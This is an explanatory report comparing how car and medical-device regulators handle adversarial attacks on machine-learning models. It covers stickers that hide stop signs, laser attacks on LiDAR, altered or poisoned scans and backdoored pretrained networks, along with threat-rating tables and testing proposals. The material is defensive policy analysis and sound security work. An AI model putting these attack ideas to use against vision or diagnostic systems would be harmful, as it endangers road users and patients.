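| UL 4600 | Safety cases for self-driving vehicles | Yes, if the safety case addresses it |

The gaps matter most when different teams apply different standards. If the safety team treats a deliberately placed sticker as a security problem and the security team treats it as a model accuracy problem, nobody tests for it.

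### A threat analysis of the sticker

ISO/SAE 21434 gives carmakers a method called threat analysis and risk assessment. Analysts identify what needs protecting, how someone could attack it, how easy that would be and how bad the result could be. They then decide what to do. LDRA's *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity* explains that analysts rate financial, operational and privacy damage as well as safety harm, which they measure the same way as ISO 26262 does.

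A hypothetical driverless car finds stop signs with a single camera model. The asset is correct detection of stop signs. If an attacker hides a sign, the car may drive into a junction and hit a cyclist, so the severity is in the top category.

A common system for rating an attack's feasibility assigns points for the effort the attack requires and adds them up. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies this system to three attack paths, with illustrative ratings.

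| Effort | Extract the car's model and design a pattern on it | Design a pattern on public models | Copy a pattern that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 (up to six months) | 4 (up to a month) | 0 (up to a day) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) | 0 (none) |
| Knowledge of the product | 7 (confidential) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
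| Total | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | High |

The feasibility rating for public models is probably too high, because it includes the effort of making one pattern but not the chance that the pattern won't work. In the rooftop test of production cars, only 2 of 30 combinations hid a sign. An attacker who expected to try about 15 patterns might need several months. That would raise the time score from 4 to 17 and the total to 24, changing the rating from high to low.

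The last column matters more. Designing a pattern may take an expert months, but once someone posts a working one online, anyone with a printer can use it. The rating can then rise from "low" to "high" overnight, without any change to the car. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to keep their risk assessments current, which would mean watching for new patterns as well as new software flaws.

The carmaker can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for instance through insurance) or accept it. To reduce it, the carmaker could add stop signs to the car's map and make the car stop if a sign is on the map or the camera detects one. If the map contains 99.5% of stop signs, a hiding pattern works only on the other 0.5%, which are probably mostly new or temporary. Unlike retraining the model, the map also protects against someone putting a bag over the sign.

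An attack on an unmapped sign could still kill someone, so it is as severe as before. A fake stop sign can also still stop the car, because the camera's detection alone is enough. The carmaker could have the car ignore signs that aren't on the map, but then it would also ignore a temporary stop sign at roadworks. It would probably be better to accept some needless stops, record the reason, and make the stops gentle enough that the car isn't hit from behind.

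### The safety case

The threat analysis supplies part of the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. One claim about the hypothetical car might be that it stops at stop signs even if someone has put a pattern on them. The argument would be that the map contains nearly all the signs and the camera usually recognises the rest. The evidence would be a survey of the map and tests of the camera.

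The strength of a safety case depends largely on which tests the carmaker includes. The share of camera frames in which a detector misses an altered sign is weak evidence by itself, as the stop-sign simulations showed. Tests of the whole car would be more useful if it approached signs at the speeds it will actually drive and faced patterns designed by people who know about its map and its sign memory. The safety case should also state which findings would undermine it, such as a pattern that hides an unmapped sign at 35 mph or a survey showing that the map is only 97% complete.

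The new UN rules on automated driving rely on safety cases. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard helps decide which attacks a car should withstand. A careful driver would recognise a stop sign with stickers on it and would be unaffected by a laser aimed at a LiDAR, so a car that fails in either case does worse than a human. A careful driver could miss a sign that someone has removed, and it seems unreasonable to demand much more of the car.

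However, if a carmaker only has to show that its cars are safer than human drivers overall, having fewer ordinary crashes could hide a serious weakness to attack.

The carmaker chooses the claims and most of the evidence in a safety case, so the case can omit attacks that the carmaker didn't consider. A missing attack is harder to notice than a bad test result, so assessors need to know enough about adversarial machine learning to ask about attacks that the document doesn't mention. UNECE requires authorities to have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. It gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples but doesn't mention machine learning.

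### Testing and operating limits

UN News (2026) reports that carmakers will have to support their safety cases with simulation, track tests and road trials. Simulation is the only practical way to try thousands of combinations of speed, light and traffic, but it reproduces some sensor attacks poorly. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records a June 2026 proposal to require carmakers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This could be one of the most useful parts of the rules for sensor attacks, because a simulator that can't represent an attack will make the car look safe from it.

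Tests with printed patterns and lasers belong on a track, because they would endanger other people on a public road. Carmakers can also pay a group, called a red team, to attack their product and try to cause a dangerous manoeuvre rather than a wrong label. Regulation 155 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" of security measures before approval, but it doesn't specify red teaming or any particular attack. So a carmaker could test its encryption and software updates thoroughly without ever showing the camera an adversarial pattern.

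Carmakers also limit where a car may drive by defining its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is meant for. These limits can reduce the harm from an attack, because a car that drives only on mapped streets at up to 30 mph depends less on reading signs and needs less distance to stop. But they can't exclude streets where someone has put up a sticker to fool the car, because the carmaker doesn't know which streets those are.

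Runtime monitors check for failures while the car drives. If a monitor finds one, the car can hand control to a driver or stop safely. This works for obvious problems, such as ice on a sensor, but a model may miss a sign without giving any indication of trouble. If a sticker caused the model to miss the sign, the most useful monitor is one with separate information, such as a map.

### Updates and monitoring in service

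If a working pattern spreads online, the carmaker may have to retrain the model and send the new version to every car. UN Regulation 156 covers the security of such updates, because an attacker who compromised them could replace the model in thousands of cars without using stickers. Under Regulation 155, the carmaker must tell the authority about any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority can ask for more tests. Retraining the model to fix one pattern can make it worse at something else, so even a quick fix may need a long test. In the meantime, the carmaker could keep its cars away from the affected junctions.

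Regulation 155 also requires carmakers to monitor vehicles on the road for attacks, to support forensic analysis, and to report the results to the authority at least once a year, or more often where relevant. An annual report is far too slow for an attack pattern that people are sharing online.

The new automated driving rules add a recorder similar to an aircraft's black box. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government that the recorder should log events such as emergency manoeuvres, requests for a person to take over, collisions and severe system failures. When one of these occurs, the recorder also saves more detailed data from before, during and after it. Conventional crash recorders typically save data only if the crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a cyclist.

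This recorder would keep a detailed record of an emergency stop caused by a phantom obstacle, but a car that drove through a hidden stop sign and hit nothing might not trigger any of the events on the list. The carmaker could find such cases by checking each car's route against the map for stop signs where it failed to stop. Repeated failures at one sign would be a good reason to send someone to inspect it.

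### The law in late 2026

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026. They apply to cars that can do all of the driving under certain conditions, including "Level 3" cars, whose driver can look away but must take over on request. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes the two sets as identical, but their legal effects differ because they belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can choose to adopt.

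The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so.

| Place | Rules on automated driving | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that apply UN Regulations, including the EU and Japan | UN Regulation 185 | Expected to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
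| United States | No federal safety standard for automated driving as of May 2026 | Congress received a bill in February 2026 |
| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with detailed rules to follow |
| China | Mandatory national standard | Awaiting approval in June 2026 |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The EU AI Act affects cars mainly through vehicle laws like this one.

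In the United States, NHTSA asked for views on the global template in January (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026), but the template doesn't change US law by itself. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US won't copy the text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA has also sought to renew its crash-reporting programme for three years with reduced requirements, which is unlikely to make attacks easier to find.

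Britain's Act creates a legal role, the Authorised Self-Driving Entity, for the company behind a self-driving car. Chen and Hynd explain that this company, rather than the person on board, would be liable for an incident while the system was in control. This gives the company a financial reason to care about attacks. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

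China helped write the global regulation on automated driving. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's national standard will have more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 cars (a Level 4 car needs no driver to take over within its operating domain). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the standard includes standardised test scenarios, but it isn't clear whether any of these involve an attack.

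### Should there be attack tests with pass marks?

The new UN rules set goals and leave carmakers to show that they have met them. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A mandatory test for attacks would instead have an authority show every new car a set of attack patterns and refuse approval if too many fooled it.

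The case for flexible rules is fairly strong, because attacks change faster than regulations. A test based on the best-known sticker patterns of 2018 to 2022 would have passed most of the functions in the rooftop test, without showing whether the cars could withstand patterns redesigned for the whole system. Carmakers could also train their models on the official patterns, but that training might give little protection against new ones. A fixed test can also be unfair to unusual designs. For example, a car that gets stop sign locations from a map might fail a camera test that has little bearing on its safety.

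The case for a pass mark is that words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "unreasonable" mean little without a number. One authority may expect tests with adversarial patterns while another has never considered them, yet other countries in the UN system would recognise approvals from both. A carmaker that expects bad results has little reason to run a test that nobody requires.

The cost of testing is not a good objection. If a share p of patterns would fool the car, the chance that n randomly chosen patterns all fail is

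(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 5% and n = 59, this probability is just under 5%. If a car withstood 59 different patterns, the authority could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 patterns of that kind would work. At five minutes per approach, the test would take about five hours. Testing many patterns once is better than testing a few patterns many times, because in the rooftop test each combination worked either every time or never.

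A more serious objection is that attackers don't choose patterns at random. If one pattern in 20 works, they will find it and use only that one. Passing the test would therefore be weak evidence that a car is secure, although failing it would be strong evidence that the car isn't. An attack test is useful as a minimum requirement alongside the safety case, but would be a poor replacement for it. The authority would need to keep its patterns secret and change them regularly. It should also count dangerous manoeuvres instead of missed detections, so that a car with a good map isn't penalised.

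Authorities might be able to introduce attack tests without a new treaty. UNECE already requires authorities that apply Regulation 155 to share their assessment methods, in enough detail to show the minimum performance levels they have adopted. One authority could add an attack test to its methods, and the others could comment on it and copy it. The United States would need a different route, but an attack test might suit its law better than a safety case does because, as Sidley notes, federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective.

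Using Regulation 155 would also cover more cars. The new automated driving rules exclude cars that a driver must constantly supervise, such as those using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Regulation 155 applies to any passenger car with at least one electronic control unit, which includes nearly every new car that reads road signs.

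## How do device makers and regulators check that diagnostic AI is secure?

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a company usually needs the FDA's permission before it can sell a diagnostic model in the United States. Since March 2023, the law has required many of these companies to include evidence of cybersecurity in their submissions. Most of this evidence concerns networks, passwords and software flaws. Attacks that alter a scan to fool the model fit less easily into this review, just as attacks that put a sticker on a stop sign fit less easily into car regulation.

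### Section 524B

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB port counts as able to connect, even if its maker never intended it to go online. Almost any product that takes scans from a hospital's PACS therefore qualifies.

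The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also provide "reasonable assurance" that the product is secure and release patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones. It must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the product.

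These duties are binding, but most of the guidance is advice, so a maker can use other methods that satisfy the law. Section 524B applies only to new submissions, so it doesn't cover a product the FDA cleared in 2021 until the maker submits a change for review.

Most diagnostic models reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can refuse clearance if new threats have made the product riskier than the older one. It gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to withstand a newly identified threat. By the same reasoning, reviewers could ask for tests against adversarial examples, even if the older product never faced such tests.

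The guidance deals well with intruders in the hospital. It recommends that makers assume an adversary controls the network and can "alter, drop, and replay packets". That assumption covers the kind of attack researchers tested covertly at a working hospital, where they intercepted CT scans. The guidance also advises makers to judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents can't show how likely an attack is. This approach suits diagnostic models, which have no public record of real attacks.

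### The draft guidance on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives more direct advice about attacks on models, but it is a draft marked "Not for implementation". The FDA made finishing it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

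The table shows how the FDA describes three threats in the draft and what it suggests doing about them.

| Threat | Description in the draft | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | "deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data" | Checking and cleaning the data, cryptographic hashes, adversarial training |
| Evasion | "craft or modify input samples to deceive models" | Adversarial training, strict checks on inputs |
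| Model theft | "infer details from or replicate models" | No separate list, though access controls, encryption and watermarks appear elsewhere |

Some of these controls are weaker than they look. A hash or digital signature can't reveal that a supplier poisoned a file before it was hashed or signed. An input check can reject a scan with missing or impossible values, but it can miss a faint adversarial change because the file still looks ordinary. A watermark may help the maker prove that someone stole its model, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

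The draft also suggests secure multi-party computation as a defence against forged data. This technique lets hospitals train a model together without showing each other their scans. It protects privacy but makes a partner's forged scans harder to spot, so it could make poisoning easier.

The draft sets fuzz testing and penetration testing as a minimum. Fuzz testing uses software to send the product malformed or unexpected files and check whether it handles them properly. In penetration testing, people try to find and exploit security flaws. Neither test measures how accurate the model is under attack. Even a fuzz test that added random noise to valid scans would be a poor substitute for an evasion attack, because random changes have far less effect than coordinated ones.

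However, makers would also have to explain why their tests suit the risks of their particular model, and a reviewer could use this requirement to ask for adversarial testing. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to AAMI CR515:2025 for help identifying those risks. This document from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation gives detailed guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

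### From threat model to hospital

A hypothetical product marks lung nodules on chest X-rays. It runs on a server in the hospital, receives X-rays from the image archive (PACS) and sends back its marks. A radiologist reads every image.

| Step | Who is responsible | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Maker | It omits an attack |
| Software bill of materials | Maker, with information from suppliers | It doesn't mention a poisoned dataset |
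| Testing | Maker, sometimes with outside testers | Nobody attacks the model itself |
| Clearance | FDA | The submission leaves out a weakness |
| Installation | Hospital, following the maker's instructions | Staff leave encryption off |
| Patch | Maker writes it, hospital usually installs it | Some hospitals never install it |

The threat model should include an intruder who alters X-rays on their way to the server, a supplier who sells poisoned training images, and someone who replaces the model through the maker's update system. Replacing the model this way could affect every hospital that uses the product. The FDA recommends a "multi-patient harm view", a diagram and explanation of how the product would withstand an attack on many patients at once. The FDA's example is a group of bedside monitors that all restart together, but the view should also cover a backdoor in a widely used model.

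The maker could program the server to reject any X-ray without a valid digital signature. But if the hospital's scanners don't sign their X-rays, the server would reject every image. The maker will probably have to let the server accept unsigned X-rays and rely on the hospital to protect the network. The guidance calls this risk transfer, and recommends it only when the maker has assessed the risk and told the hospital about it.

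The software bill of materials would list components such as the operating system and the library that decodes DICOM files, with their versions and the dates when support ends. If someone finds a flaw in one version of that library, a hospital with 60 products could search their lists for that version instead of asking each supplier.

The list is less helpful against poisoning. The FDA's recommendations for it cover software components but don't mention training data or pretrained networks, either of which can introduce a backdoor. A maker could voluntarily add the name and source of its pretrained network. If researchers later found a backdoor in that network, hospitals could identify the affected products just as quickly.

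The FDA recommends that penetration test reports state who did the testing, how independent the testers were, how long the testing took and what it found. The maker of the nodule product should also attack the model. A white-box attack would show the worst case. A transfer attack from a public pretrained network would be more realistic, and it could work well if the product's model started from the same network.

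The maker could then show some of the altered X-rays to radiologists using the product. The FDA already treats reader studies as the usual main evidence for imaging tools that assist clinicians. It cites the principle of assessing "the performance of the Human-AI Team" from *Good Machine Learning Practice*, guidelines that American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021. Adding altered images to a reader study would cost little compared with running a new one, and would show how often the radiologist catches the model's error.

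After clearance, a device's security depends heavily on the hospital. The maker's instructions should list the network connections the product needs, the recommended firewall settings, and how to install updates and keep logs. But section 524B puts no duties on the hospital, and these instructions don't help if staff leave encryption off, as in the 2019 CT study.

The maker of a diagnostic device may not notice an attack on it. In a 510(k) review, the FDA generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring the product's performance after sale. Makers still have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a tumour that an attacker hid would probably look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

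### Patching the software and retraining the model

A flaw in the DICOM library is fairly easy to fix. The maker replaces the library, tests the product and releases an update. The FDA recommends that makers track how long a patch takes to produce and how long it takes to reach every device. If the maker needs 15 days and hospitals take another 60 on average, cutting the maker's time to 5 days would reduce the average exposure only from 75 days to 65. Helping hospitals install patches faster would be more useful.

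If the weakness is in the model, the maker may have to retrain it. Retraining can change the model's output for any patient, including the vast majority whose scans nobody has attacked. So the maker has to check that the new version still finds disease and works for different groups of patients and on different scanners.

This takes a lot of data. If a model finds 90% of cancers in a test set with 500 cancers, the 95% margin of error is about

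1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

At the lung cancer rate in the English trial, a maker would need about 84,000 new X-rays to include 500 cancers. It can use archived cases instead. Testing the old and new versions of the model on the same scans also makes small differences easier to detect. But a maker that keeps adjusting its model until it passes the same test may only be fitting the model to that test, so the FDA recommends keeping the test data hidden from the developers.

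The new version may also need another FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the maker doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers, but other modifications can still require one.

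The maker of the nodule product could plan to retrain its model on newly published attacks every six months. It would release the new version only if the attacks worked less often and accuracy on ordinary X-rays stayed within a stated limit. The plan would speed up the most common fix but would probably not cover an unexpected attack that required a different kind of model. It can also delay the first clearance, because the FDA may ask for revisions before it authorises the product, as RAPS (2024) reported about an earlier version of the guidance.

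The FDA's cybersecurity guidance lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same, and recommends less security documentation for such changes. Retraining usually fits that description, but it can make a model easier or harder to fool, and it can introduce a backdoor if the new training data is poisoned. It would be better to treat retraining a diagnostic model as a change that may affect security. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask how retraining affects security.

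Until a new version is ready, the hospital can switch the model off and have radiologists read the X-rays without it. This would slow them down, but patients would still get a diagnosis.

### European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires most diagnostic software to pass an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products and their makers. Makers must take information security into account during development and tell hospitals what protection the software needs. They must also evaluate the product clinically and monitor it after sale.

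The AI Act adds requirements for the model itself. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic models, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must address threats such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The two laws are meant to work together, so a maker can combine the paperwork and have one notified body assess compliance with both.

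Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act doesn't yet apply to medical device makers. The Act set a start date of August 2027 for AI in products that already need an outside assessment, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to a year. On either timetable, a company that launches a diagnostic model in late 2026 only has to meet the security requirements of the EU's older medical device regulation.

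In *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed EU and international documents on diagnostic imaging collected in spring 2025. They found that EU law requires robustness and cybersecurity, while international bodies mostly just recommend robustness. They also found that makers can comply using a wide range of technical measures, some much more effective than others. For example, one maker could call its model robust after testing it against a single weak attack, while a competitor used adaptive attacks.

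An attack on a model that detected COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays cut its accuracy from 96.51% to 10.13%, and the model diagnosed pneumonia in one healthy image with 99.94% confidence. EU law requires makers to disclose accuracy, but a buyer who saw only the 96.51% figure would not know how far it could fall under attack.

Parchmann and colleagues want binding international rules. These could help against attackers who operate across borders, but they can't require a reliable defence because none exists yet. Agreeing on how to measure robustness would probably be more useful, since the paper notes that the word means different things in different fields. A standard measure would have to specify the attack, the size of the changes, and what the attacker knows. Buyers could then compare products even if none was fully secure.

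The standard IEC 81001-5-1 covers security activities throughout the life of health software, including design, testing and updates. The FDA names it as one framework makers could follow, but warns that it may only partly meet the agency's recommendations on testing. Compliance is reasonable evidence that a maker looks for vulnerabilities systematically, but much weaker evidence that the model can withstand an adversarial example.

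### What the public can learn from a clearance

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind most of its marketing decisions. In its draft AI guidance, the FDA says these summaries should describe AI products in enough detail for users to understand the decision, and it asks makers to put cybersecurity information in a separate part of the submission. A maker could therefore test its model against attacks, report the results to the FDA and leave them out of the summary.

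No one seems to have published a count of how many summaries mention adversarial testing, but producing one wouldn't be hard. The FDA had authorised 1,039 AI tools for imaging, and reading their summaries at five minutes each would take about 87 hours. A random sample would be quicker. If none of 100 sampled summaries mentioned adversarial testing, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all summaries did.

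Even a full count would show only what makers publish. If a summary doesn't mention adversarial testing, the maker may have done none or kept the results confidential. Makers have a good reason to keep some details secret, because publishing a working attack would help criminals. But they could safely publish the type of attack, the size of the changes and the resulting loss of accuracy. Hospitals could use this information to decide whether a product is suitable for clearing scans that no radiologist will read.

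### How this compares with driving

| | Driving system | Diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale in the US | The carmaker certifies the vehicle | The FDA usually reviews the product |
| Who might catch an error | A supervising driver, or nobody in a driverless car | Usually a radiologist |
| Time to catch it | Often a few seconds at most | Minutes to days |
| Where an attacker can reach it | Public roads | Mainly the systems of the hospital or its suppliers |
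| Who installs a fix | Usually the carmaker, remotely | Usually the hospital |
| What happens without the model | The car has to stop or a person has to drive | A radiologist reads the scan |

Because medicine moves more slowly than driving, it can use some defences that would be too slow for a car, such as randomized smoothing. A hospital can also repeat a suspicious scan, but a car can't redo its approach to a pedestrian.

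Carmakers have more control over their products after sale than makers of diagnostic AI do. A robotaxi company owns its fleet, so it can update every car or take them all off the road. The maker of a diagnostic model may have hundreds of customers, each with its own network, scanners and update schedule. But a hospital can keep most strangers out of its network, a protection that robotaxis lack on public streets.

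The radiologist is probably medicine's biggest advantage, but mainly against faint image changes that fool only the model. Suppose such an attack hides a tumour from the model 90% of the time, and the radiologist still sees 80% of the tumours that the model misses. The tumour then goes unreported 18% of the time. If the hospital lets the model clear normal scans alone, that figure rises to 90% with the same model and attack. A maker that wants to sell an advisory product for this new use should therefore have to repeat its security tests without the radiologist.
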